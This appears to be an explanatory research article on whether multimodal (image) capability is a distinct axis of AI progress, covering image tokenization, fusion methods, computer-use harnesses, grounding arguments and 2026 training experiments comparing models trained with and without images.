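# Whether multimodal capability is a main axis of AI progress beyond text-only models

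## What it means to call multimodal capability an axis of progress

Multimodal capability is the ability of an AI model to work with more than one kind of data, such as text together with images, sound or video. The chatbots of the early 2020s grew out of language models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of writing to predict the next piece of a text. A text-only model takes in and produces only text, including computer code. A multimodal model also takes in at least one other kind of data, usually images. Increasingly these include screenshots, because a model that can interpret a screenshot has a way to operate the software it shows.

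Leading models now routinely accept images, but it is less clear how much this matters to their progress. Image understanding might be one of the main directions of AI progress, or it might mostly follow from a general capability that developers build using text and code.

The models in question mainly take images as input and produce text. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates such models from those that generate images, audio or video, and from a smaller group that does both. Interpreting a picture and drawing one are different abilities, and developers often build separate models for them. OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, analyses images, but requests for new pictures go to a separate family called GPT Image. Image and video generation therefore matters to this question only as a competing product that developers spend money on and sell.

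OpenAI published CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, in January 2021, according to its *Model Card*; AIwire's *OpenAI Extends GPT-3 to Combine NLP with Images* (2021) gives the day as January 5. Unlike CLIP, GPT-4 could hold a conversation. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* dates early access to GPT-4's image input to March 2023, though OpenAI limited that access to a single partner at launch. Image input reached paying ChatGPT users after September 25, 2023, the date of OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023). Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), published on October 22, opened a public beta of a model that operates a computer through its screen. Anthropic called it the first such beta from a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. The same announcement said the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku would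 launch as a text-only model, with image input to follow, so even then a leading developer was willing to release a new model that could not take images.

### Three senses of "main axis"

Calling multimodal capability a "main axis of progress" can mean at least three things: that it is a focus of research, that it lets models do new things, or that skill with images varies separately from skill at everything else. People often offer evidence for one as though it settled the others. The abstract of OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023) shows how easily the first two can be confused. It reports that some people view additional kinds of input as "a key frontier in artificial intelligence research and development", and then that such inputs could let language models solve new tasks. Neither remark is evidence for the third meaning.

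The last of these is the statistical sense, in which an axis is a dimension on which models differ independently of general capability. Vision is an axis in this sense only if a model's scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge are not enough to predict how well it reads a chart. A steep rise in image scores does not by itself show this.

In the competitive sense, an axis is a direction in which developers invest and try to beat one another. The evidence for such an axis is what developers release, what they spend and what customers pay for.

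In the functional sense, multimodal capability is an axis of progress if it gives models abilities and risks that text-only models lack. The natural test is to remove the image input, keep everything else the same, and see which tasks the model can no longer do. Harmful tasks count, as do attacks that work only on models that accept images.

A yes on one of these does not imply a yes on the others. If every developer added image input in the same year, and skill with images then rose in lockstep with skill at mathematics, there would be plenty of investment and the models would do things no text-only model could, but a statistician would find no separate dimension in the scores. Models might well differ in their skill at Welsh verse for reasons unrelated to their general capability, such as how much Welsh each developer collected, even if no company cared about it. Companies could also compete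 hard over screen-reading features that add little, if customers could get the same work done with code.

### How an image enters a language model

Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks that process a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a vector for each. Every layer then updates each vector using information from others in the sequence. These calculations don't require the vectors to come from words.

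To give a model an image, software first cuts it into a grid of small square patches. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The model multiplies this list of numbers, x, by a matrix of learned weights, W, to produce an image token, e = Wx, which is a vector of the same length as the word vectors. The image tokens go before or between the words in the sequence, and the model's layers process everything together. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes this arrangement, with training that scores the model only on the text it predicts. The model therefore learns to use whatever in the images helps it predict the surrounding words, without ever having to reproduce an image.

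That is the simplest version, but most models add a vision encoder, a separate network that processes the patches together before they are combined with text. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used an encoder with 27 layers and 0.4 billion parameters (learned weights) alongside language models with 1.7 and 4 billion. CLIP is an early example of how developers train such encoders. OpenAI trained it to pick, out of 32,768 random snippets of text, the one that had accompanied a given image on the internet (OpenAI, *CLIP*). An encoder that can do this has learned to represent the kinds of things people write next to pictures, but it may not have learned much else. OpenAI found, for example, that CLIP was only slightly better than guessing at counting the objects in an image.

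The number of image tokens depends on the size of the image and of the patches. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, split into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, gives 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 image tokens. About 750 words of English would take up the same number of tokens.

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) set a limit of 512 patches per image for prompts that had to hold several worked examples. Under that limit, the largest square grid is 22 by 22, or 484 patches, so the software has to shrink the image to 704 by 704 pixels before dividing it, which removes more than half the pixels. A letter 16 pixels high becomes 11 pixels high, and no later layer of the network can restore the lost detail.

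Commercial services work the same way. At GPT-6 Astra's "high" detail setting, OpenAI allows 2,500 patches per image. A picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels would need 4,096, so the service reduces it to 1,600 by 1,600. For computer use and other images with fine detail, OpenAI recommends the "original" setting, which keeps the full size up to 30,000 patches. A screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels then takes 120 × 68 = 8,160 patches, and the customer pays for all of them. Brown and colleagues faced the same trade-off. They trained on images of 256 tokens and moved up to 1,024 before testing, because reading text and charts requires finer detail. When a model fails to read small print, the cause may therefore be its token budget rather than poor understanding.

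### Late fusion and native training

Developers also have to decide when to introduce images into training. In late fusion, they take a language model already trained on text, attach a separately trained image encoder through a small connecting layer, and continue training on images paired with text. This reuses expensive earlier training. Its drawback, according to Wu and colleagues, is that the language model and the encoder were first trained separately, on different data and with different objectives. In native multimodal training, which many researchers call early fusion, a single model learns from text and images together from the start.

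Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, treat the difference purely as one of timing. Their models go through some amount of text-only training before the images come in, and native training is simply the case where that amount is zero. (In their experiments the balance of advantages tilted towards native training as models grew.)

Late fusion was still the dominant method in mid-2026, according to Wu and colleagues. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift away from it and gives Meta's Llama 4, Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as examples of early fusion. *Perception, Reason, Think, and Plan* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 540 publications, traces this movement from separate modules for each task to systems unified by a language model. Fully native reasoning models were still a prospect at the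 time.

Researchers do not agree on these labels. An and colleagues classify models by architecture and reserve "early fusion" for those with no separate encoder. They call Kimi K2.5 "mid-fusion" because an encoder feeds its shared network. Both classifications can be right, because when the images arrive and whether there is an encoder are separate choices, which developers combine freely. Liew and colleagues train natively with a ready-made encoder. Kimi K3, as Brown and colleagues describe it, has an encoder that is trained from scratch alongside the language model, and a recent model from Thinking Machines Lab has none.

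The more useful distinction here is when images enter training, because that determines what a model learned before it had any visual input. Late fusion adds images after the model has trained on text, so any reasoning ability it already had came from text alone. This makes it natural to think of vision as an addition to a general capability. Native training uses images and text together from the start, but that doesn't show that the images contributed to the model's reasoning. Testing that requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one component, here the images, and keeps the rest fixed.

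### Operating a computer, with and without the screen

Computer use means operating software as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A surrounding program carries out the model's actions on the machine. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* illustrates this with a user who wants a picture of a cat saved to the desktop. The program sends the model this request and a list of 17 available actions. The model requests a screenshot, and the program returns one, which enters the sequence as image tokens. The model then replies with an action, such as a left click 512 pixels across and 742 down. The program performs the click and sends back a new screenshot. This loop continues until the model replies without requesting an action or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

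Choosing the point to click requires visual grounding, which means matching words to a place in an image. If the program shrinks a screenshot to save tokens, it has to scale the model's coordinates back up before clicking. The model can also use a zoom action, which returns one region of the screen at full resolution, to read a small label. It can request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. This saves time, but if the click misses, the typing lands in the wrong place, so Anthropic tells developers to stop a batch at the first failure. Anthropic also warns that the model sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after every step.

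A model can operate a computer without seeing the screen. A program can give it the accessibility tree, a plain-text description of the on-screen controls that operating systems and browsers maintain for blind users' screen readers. An entry might give a control's type (button), its name (Save) and whether it is active. The model can also bypass the screen by writing a command or short script that works on files directly. A one-line command can rename two hundred photographs, which would take hundreds of clicks on the screen. Anthropic notes that its model typically uses a command-line tool and a text editor alongside the screen. For tasks that stay inside web pages, Anthropic recommends a browser tool that works on the page itself.

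These alternatives complicate the functional sense of "axis". A text-only model can use an accessibility tree or write a script, so an AI system's success at a computer task does not by itself show that the system needed vision.

### Benchmarks and harnesses

Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let researchers compare models on equal terms. A benchmark score is only a stand-in for the ability people care about. OpenAI's paper on CLIP compared some vision models to a student who passes an exam by studying only past years' questions, and tested the comparison on CLIP itself. Fitting a simple classifier on top of CLIP with data from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, raised its ImageNet score by almost 10% but did not improve its average score on seven other sets of images. A rising image score can therefore reflect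 training aimed at the test.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that supplies a model's inputs and tools and carries out its actions, such as the program that takes screenshots and performs clicks in computer use. When Anthropic launched computer use in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, using screenshots alone. Given more steps per task, the same model completed 22.0%. Models have since far surpassed both scores, but that gain came from the extra steps rather than from better visual ability. A harness that also supplies an accessibility tree or a command line can change a result more fundamentally, since the model may then pass a test of "computer use" while barely using the screenshots.

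## The theoretical argument over learning from text alone

Late fusion makes sense if a model can get most of its understanding from text and add vision afterwards. Critics have long argued that it can't, because words get their meaning from things outside language. They disagree about what text lacks, and few of their arguments directly imply that language models need pictures.

### Symbols defined by other symbols

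In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything independently of the people who interpret its output. He called this the symbol grounding problem and illustrated it with a person who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more characters, and the search never reaches the things the characters refer to. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) extends the point to written language, arguing that text is just as ungrounded because words are symbols too.

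*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Harnad himself was criticising only symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and that he hoped to solve the problem by combining such programs with neural networks. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his solution, in which perception sorts sensory input into categories, those categories ground an elementary set of symbols, and combinations of these symbols supply the rest of the language. For example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence.

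If that is right, a model needs some sensory data, but perhaps not much. The argument assumes that relations among symbols, however many there are, can never give them meaning. This is easy to accept for a dictionary but less obvious for trillions of words of reports, instructions and arguments about the world.

### Form and meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models. They define form as the observable marks or sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents they can convey. The intent of "Open the window!" is roughly the speaker's wish that the listener open a particular window. Training text contains the expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only to predict text has no way to learn how the two are paired.

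Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. It has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict how one islander replies to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well. Then the other islander, chased by a bear and holding a couple of sticks, asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" to anything. GPT-2, a language model of the time, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

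The argument contains two claims. The first follows from defining meaning as a link to something outside language. Under that definition, a pure text predictor lacks meaning, and no test score could show otherwise. The second is a prediction that this lack will show up in the model's behaviour and that training on more text will not help.

The prediction has not held up well. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) found that the 2022 version of GPT-3 was much less prone to bizarre answers than the 2020 version, though it still made subtler mistakes. *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) reports that GPT-3 also solved many of the abstract puzzles set by the psychologist Taylor Webb. Current chatbots can suggest what to do about a bear. People write down much of what they see, so a language model's training text includes survival guides, physics textbooks and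 countless descriptions of bears, whereas the octopus overheard only two people. A model can learn from this text that sticks have weight and that rope can bind them together, even if it could not pick out a bear in a photograph.

Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained purely on predicting text, and developers now train chatbots further on human ratings and on the results of running code. Bender and Koller accept that information of this kind can supply partial grounding. Code that includes tests, for instance, shows which outputs go with which inputs. A chatbot's success therefore doesn't prove that form alone is enough, but that success weakens the case for images, since ratings and test results are not visual.

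Bender and Koller also did not think that images alone would be enough. In another thought experiment, a system trained on English text and a huge collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two, still can't say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They also cite a report that Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German. By their argument, a system needs a link between words and the world, which captions can provide and interaction with people may provide better.

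### LeCun's byte count

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, compares the amount of text used to train a language model with the amount of data that reaches a child's brain through the eyes by the age of four. He makes this argument in the slides for a September 2025 talk, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*.

The text comes to 3 × 10¹³ tokens at 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds. LeCun assumes 2 million optic nerve fibres carrying 1 byte per second each, so the child receives 2 × 10⁶ bytes per second and about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes in all, roughly 28% more than the text contains.

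Eighteen months earlier the gap was far larger. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, put the child 50 times ahead.

| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Bytes of text | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bytes per second per nerve fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Bytes through the eyes by age four | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ |
| Child's total divided by model's | about 58 | about 1.3 |

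The text total grew 4.5-fold, but LeCun made a larger change by cutting his estimate for each fibre tenfold. That estimate is too uncertain for the comparison to establish whether the child or the model has received more data. LeCun has since described the two totals as about equal, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

From this sum, LeCun concludes in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that most of what people know comes from observing and interacting with the world, not from language. This follows only if bytes are a fair measure of how much there is to learn. By his formula, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes, the same amount as 16,000 books of 100,000 words each. Visual data is highly redundant, because each moment looks much like the one before. Text is redundant too, but a sentence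 usually records something that somebody thought worth writing down.

Redundancy can help a model that learns by prediction, because such a model needs regularities. It can learn about gravity, for example, from videos in which dropped cups always fall. But it learns much less from the thousandth video than from the first, even though the thousandth takes up as many bytes.

People who are blind from birth are a more direct problem for the argument, because they receive almost none of these bytes. A response to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests including blind and deafblind people in such comparisons and counting the images that leading models now train on. The example of blind people is evidence against treating visual data as the main source of general reasoning. It doesn't solve Harnad's problem, because blind people still have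 touch, hearing and a lifetime of interaction.

### Models of the physical world

As a remedy, LeCun proposes a world model, a system that estimates the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. A machine with a good world model could plan by simulating sequences of actions and choosing one that reaches its goal. According to Brown University's (2026) report on a talk he gave there, LeCun wants such systems to learn from images, video, audio and scientific data.

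LeCun does not endorse today's multimodal models either. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says that turning video into image tokens and training a large model to predict the next frames doesn't work very well, because most visual detail is unpredictable. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts in an abstract representation that leaves such detail out. Most current multimodal models learn only by predicting text, so they don't practise what LeCun cares about, which is predicting what will happen next in a scene.

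Some of LeCun's specific claims about language models have not held up well. In his 2024 slides, he lists "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things these models are not good for. He also argues that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001 and n = 5,000, that is less than 1%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. In his 2025 slides, he repeats the formula but also acknowledges AI systems that "do math problems, prove theorems", even though the formula implies that long proofs are unlikely to be correct. His examples of what AI still lacks are now household robots and fully self-driving cars.

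He can reply that the successful systems are no longer pure language models. He told Manyika that some of them generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best, which he regards as a primitive form of search. That is a fair point about architecture, but search doesn't give a system visual input. The progress in mathematics is still evidence that learning from text doesn't limit abstract reasoning, though it leaves open whether it limits a system's ability to deal with physical objects.

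Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist behind ImageNet, concentrates on physical space. Her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds* calls spatial intelligence AI's next frontier. The Decoder quotes her examples, which include Watson and Crick working out the structure of DNA with metal and wire models. Li says that the manipulation and visualisation behind such discoveries cannot "be captured in text alone". She also wrote that leading multimodal models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, as the University of Virginia School of Data Science's *Spatial Intelligence* reports. Those models already accepted images, so Li's complaint is that image input is not enough. The announcement of her July 2026 interview, *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*, similarly raises the possibility that robots need a fundamentally different kind of training from language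 models. (Li and LeCun both lead companies that build world models.)

Taken literally, the premise about text is too strong, because text can describe a molecule as a list of atomic coordinates. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note in *Back into Plato's Cave* that text could even list an image's pixel values, which would preserve the information but lose the structure that makes images useful. Li's argument is more convincing as a claim about what is easy to learn from each kind of data, and only experiments can settle that.

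### Do text models and image models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks grow and train on more data, their internal representations converge on a common representation of the world, whether they learn from text, images or something else. Supporters of text-only training have taken this to mean that models might as well learn from text, the most convenient source, though the same reasoning would justify training only on images.

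The usual test starts with a set of captioned pictures. For each picture i, researchers find the k other pictures whose vectors are closest in a vision model, then the k captions whose vectors are closest to the picture's caption in a language model. The score is the overlap between the two sets of neighbours:

s(i) = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

If k is 10 and three neighbours match, the score is 0.3. The researchers then average the scores over all the pictures. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures, for which random matching would score about 0.01, and found that stronger language models agreed more closely with vision models. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also reported convergence, and found that the shared structure tracked human judgments.

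Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) show in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* how much visual structure a model can pick up from text. They paired vision models trained without captions with text embedding models, which turn a passage into a vector for comparison. On two sets of pictures with human-written captions, the overlap between the paired models exceeded 0.3, which was higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, a model OpenAI trained specifically to match the two. A newer model built for the same purpose did better than the separately trained pairs, and two models trained on the same kind of data reached about 0.5.

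This is a striking result for models that had never seen a picture, but the language model receives a caption written by someone who had looked at the picture. The test shows that the model groups descriptions of scenes in somewhat the same way as a vision model groups the scenes.

Koepke and colleagues provide the strongest published challenge to convergence. They kept k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, at 10 and enlarged the collection from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, which gave every picture much closer neighbours. The overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 under the same enlargements. When they instead let k grow to 1% of the collection, the agreement between vision and language held steady. Both kinds of model put cars near other cars, but the vision model's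 closest match may be a car in the same pose, and the language model's a car of the same make. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words.

They also found that recent, stronger language models no longer agreed more with vision models, at least when they measured strength by reasoning benchmarks. Herbst and colleagues partly answer this by using detailed captions, with which they found a correlation of 0.66 between agreement with a vision model and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But their main comparisons still used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so they do not support the claim about fine detail.

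*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a separate worry. It compared language models with one another and found a similarity of 0.864 for untrained models with random weights, against 0.612 for trained ones, which suggests that some apparent convergence comes from shared design. Because it used a different measure and no vision models, it bears less directly on the comparison with images than the work of Koepke and colleagues. Their results support a modest version of the hypothesis, in which text conveys the broad categories of the visible world but loses much of the detail within them.

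### Where the predictions differ

Suppose a developer trains two models on the same text and also trains one of them on images. If learning from text alone limits reasoning, the model with images should do better even on tasks that contain only text. Its advantage should also grow with scale, as larger models exhaust what they can learn from text. If text already contains enough information for a model to learn to reason, adding images should improve performance on visual tasks but leave text scores about the same.

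Other views imply a result somewhere in between. On Harnad's account, a small amount of visual data might be enough, so the gain would appear early and then level off. If representations do converge, images are another source of evidence about the same world and should help most when text is scarce. Herbst and colleagues found no significant correlation between agreement with vision models and scores on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, so any benefit may be greater for knowledge of the world than for mathematics. LeCun could easily accept a null result, because he doubts that current training methods make good use of images.

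The comparison is hard to run fairly. If the developer fixes the total amount of training, images displace text, and a lower text score may only reflect the missing text. If the developer adds images without removing text, the model with images gets more training overall. Images also usually come with captions, which are extra text about the visible world, so the text-only model should train on those captions too.

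## What images add to a language model in training experiments

Researchers ran several versions of this comparison in 2026. The most direct came from a group at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong and another at Meta. Both groups trained models from scratch, because it is hard to tell what images add to a model already trained on text.

Wu and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models of six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, which are the parameters the model uses for each token. Every model trained on the same 250 billion tokens of text. Some trained only on this text, while others also received 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens from captioned images and web documents that mix text and images, so they got more training overall. Wu and colleagues calculated how much of that extra training a model needs just to match a text-only one.

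### The cost of matching a text-only model

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the compute is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens. With r multimodal tokens for every text token, total compute is (1 + r) times the text compute. The largest mixture has 75 billion multimodal tokens and 250 billion text tokens, so r = 0.3.

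The yardstick is loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. As text compute grows, the loss on text falls along a curve:

L = E + (K_r / C_text)^β

Here E is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, and β sets how fast the loss falls. Wu and colleagues fitted one E and one β to all the mixtures, and a separate constant K_r to each mixture. A smaller K_r means that a model needs less text compute to reach a given loss.

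Now suppose a text-only model with compute C₀ reaches some loss, and a model with images has to match it. Setting the two curves equal cancels E and β, which leaves K_r / C_text = K₀ / C₀. The text compute that the second model needs is therefore

C_text = (K_r / K₀) × C₀ = Γ × C₀

and its total compute is (1 + r) × Γ × C₀. At r = 0.3 the fitted Γ is 0.899, so the total is 1.3 × 0.899 = 1.169 times that of the text-only model. Matching it costs 16.9% more compute, although the multimodal tokens add 30% to the training run. The table gives the results for all three mixtures, with the text-only model's compute set to 100. The last column follows from the others.

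| r | Γ | Text compute | Multimodal compute | Total | Text compute saved per unit of multimodal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 95.2 | 9.5 | 104.7 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | 91.5 | 18.3 | 109.8 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 89.9 | 27.0 | 116.9 | 0.37 |

The multimodal data is a poor way to improve text prediction for a developer with plenty of text and limited compute, because each unit of compute spent on it replaces at most half a unit spent on text. It is more useful to a developer running out of text. At r = 0.3, the highest share of multimodal data tested, a model reaches the same loss with 10% less text compute, though the return shrinks as the share grows.

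The rule has two weaknesses. It compares the best model at each budget, so a model of one particular size may not catch up. It also assumes that every mixture has the same floor E. If training on text alone limits what a model can learn, adding images should lower the floor, but a fit with a shared floor cannot show this.

Models trained with and without images scored about the same on 16 text benchmarks. At 3 billion parameters, the text-only model averaged 44.8% and the model trained with the most images averaged 46.0%. With images, the score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 48.8% to 52.4%, while the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, fell from 45.0% to 40.8%.

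Wu and colleagues found a clear gain in spatial reasoning. On SpatialEval, a benchmark of questions about mazes and maps described entirely in words, the models trained with images did better than the text-only models, by a margin that widened with model size. The final scores were 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter text-only model and 41.4% for its counterpart trained with the most images. However, that gap depends a good deal on which checkpoint is used, since the text-only model had scored 40.3% one checkpoint earlier.

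### Replacing the pictures with blanks

Even a reliable gain could come from the accompanying captions and articles, which the text-only model never received, rather than from the images themselves. *More Than Seeing*, a follow-up to that study, separates these effects by training two models at each of the same six sizes. One received the images as usual. The other had the same captions, data order, sequence lengths and training settings, and differed only in receiving an identical blank padding token in place of every image token.

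The two models performed almost identically on ordinary text. The gap between them, measured as the blank model's extra loss divided by the image model's loss, ranged from −0.095% to +0.128% across all sizes and budgets, with a mean of −0.006%. The loss floors fitted separately for the two conditions were also close, at 1.829 and 1.831. So there is no sign that images lower the floor for text prediction, at least at this scale.

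This result also changes how to interpret the compensation rule. If blank images leave text loss unchanged, the 10% saving in text compute at r = 0.3 can't have come from the images. It most likely came from the text around them, which gives the model more text to train on.

Images helped models predict the text that accompanied them, as one would expect, since a caption about a red bus is easier to predict when the bus is in view. This advantage grew from 3.35% to 8.09% as the compute used on multimodal data rose about 24-fold. It followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.256, so each doubling of compute increased the advantage by roughly a fifth. Larger models evidently get more out of a picture, but they are given the picture when they make the prediction, so we can't tell from this result whether they reason better without one.

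The blank model is a good control for visual content, but it is less useful for deciding how a developer should spend money, because it wastes compute on positions that contain nothing. A developer without images would train on more text instead.

*More Than Seeing* is also not fully independent of the earlier work. Most of its authors also worked on the paper by Wu and colleagues, and its largest image model has almost exactly the same benchmark scores at each checkpoint as their largest model at r = 0.3, so the two papers appear to report the same training run. The blank models are new evidence, but the image side of the comparison has not been repeated, and each condition was trained only once at each model size.

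### Which spatial skills improve

*More Than Seeing* then tested both models on 15 spatial benchmarks written entirely in text. At 3 billion parameters, the image model averaged 44.25% and the blank model 39.87%, a difference of 4.38 points. Both had trained on the same words, so the difference must come from the pictures, unless it is chance variation between runs.

Scale raised scores far more than images did. The blank model's average rose from 15.10% at 71 million parameters to 39.87% at 3 billion, a gain of nearly 25 points without any visual information. The advantage from images did not grow steadily. It was 3.62 points at 128 million parameters, disappeared at 340 million, stood at about 1.2 points for the next two sizes and then jumped to 4.38. It would take repeated runs to tell whether the last figure reflects a growing benefit from images at larger scale or just noise.

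The gains were uneven across skills. Averaged over the training of the largest model, they were:

| Skill tested in text | Mean gain from images (points) |
|---|---|
| Symbolic planning (stacking blocks in a given order) | 5.19 |
| Navigation (following routes, solving mazes) | 3.02 |
| Localisation (finding or counting described objects) | 2.88 |
| Spatial relations, geometry, physical common sense | within 0.6 of zero |

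At the final checkpoint, the image model led in all six groups, but its lead in the last three had not persisted through training. The authors interpret this to mean that images help a model keep track of an arrangement while it changes. A model can often tell which of two objects lies further left by applying a verbal rule, and a question about whether a wooden spoon will melt draws on facts that people write down. The authors' interpretation fits the results, though they grouped the benchmarks themselves and say that the groups overlap.

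The most detailed results come from Blocksworld, the planning test, in which the model has to write out a complete list of actions that builds a tower. One illegal action makes the whole answer wrong. The image model solved 27.6% of the problems and the blank model 21.0%. On one ten-block problem, the image model built the whole tower from the bottom up in 18 legal actions in all four attempts. The blank model stopped after six actions with one of the nine required relations in place.

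Across all 1,964 responses, though, the image model broke the rules more often. It attempted an impossible move, such as picking up a block with another on top, in 882 responses, compared with 427 for the blank model. The blank model more often wrote a legal plan that failed to reach the goal, and nearly three quarters of those plans were too short to succeed. The image model therefore seems to track the target arrangement for longer without following the rules any better at each step. Correct answers on other tasks could also come with faulty reasoning. The authors read 96 explanations from the two sets of models on eight problems, and of the 27 with accepted answers, only 13 were consistent throughout.

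### Language helps vision more than vision helps language

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, the Meta group (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained its models on a harder visual task, generating images, as well as on predicting text. LeCun is a co-author, and the introduction includes a version of his argument, describing text as "a lossy compression of reality". The experiments therefore help test an objection he could raise to the Tencent results, that those models never had to predict anything visual.

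Even so, the effect on language was small. Tong and colleagues compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models that also received 520 billion multimodal tokens. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Adding silent, unlabelled video slightly improved perplexity on web text, while adding captioned images made it worse. They suspected the captions were the cause, and found that the kinds of caption least like ordinary web text tended to worsen perplexity the most.

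That appears to contradict the saving in text compute that Wu and colleagues found, possibly because the Tencent data included whole web documents with pictures, whose prose resembles other web text much more than captions do. In both cases, the words that came with the images seem to have affected the models' language ability more than the images did.

The effect was larger in the other direction, from text to images. When Tong and colleagues added text while holding the amount of visual data fixed, the models generated better images. They also trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and others on 20 billion such tokens plus 80 billion tokens of other data. The mixed models all answered image questions better, even when the other data was plain text. Developers who want a model to understand images may therefore do well to make much of its training data plain text.

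*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (August 2026), which shares an author with that work, tested each direction of transfer in turn. The experiments started with 50 billion tokens of one kind of data and added as many as 200 billion tokens of another.

- Adding text to visual data improved every category of image understanding, most of all questions that require background knowledge or reading text in the image. It improved image generation too.
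- Adding image-understanding data to text slightly lowered language scores, which the authors also attribute to the style of captions.
- Adding image-generation data to either of the others had no clear effect.

Adding data also adds training, so the first result alone could be due to the extra training. But the second experiment added the same amount of training and language scores fell, so extra training can't explain the asymmetry.

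The same paper also reports experiments with computer-drawn scenes, which allowed a single concept to be removed. When yellow objects were kept in the image questions but removed from the drawing task, the model could not draw yellow. Spatial relations, size and number carried over from understanding to drawing to some extent, but almost nothing carried over from drawing to understanding, apart from a little help with counting. However, a model that had drawn a colour without answering questions about it later learned to recognise that colour faster than one that had never been trained on it.

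*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports an experiment that paired text with images of increasing complexity. Compared with training on text alone, plain single-colour rectangles improved text perplexity by 0.211 and random noise improved it by 0.183, while natural photographs made it worse by 0.075. Plain rectangles teach a model nothing about the physical world, so the improvement must have had another cause, perhaps some effect on how the shared parts of the network train. When text and images shared all of the network's weights, the same rectangles made text perplexity worse by 0.272. A small change in text loss after adding images, in either direction, is therefore weak evidence about grounding.

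### How much visual data a model needs

Tong and colleagues estimated how much visual data developers need by training models of many sizes at several compute budgets and finding the best size at each. For a standard network trained on text, the best amount of data grew as C^0.53 and the best model size as C^0.47, where C is the compute budget, so a bigger budget should go about equally to more data and a larger model. For vision, the exponents were 0.63 for data and 0.37 for model size, so more of the increase should go to data.

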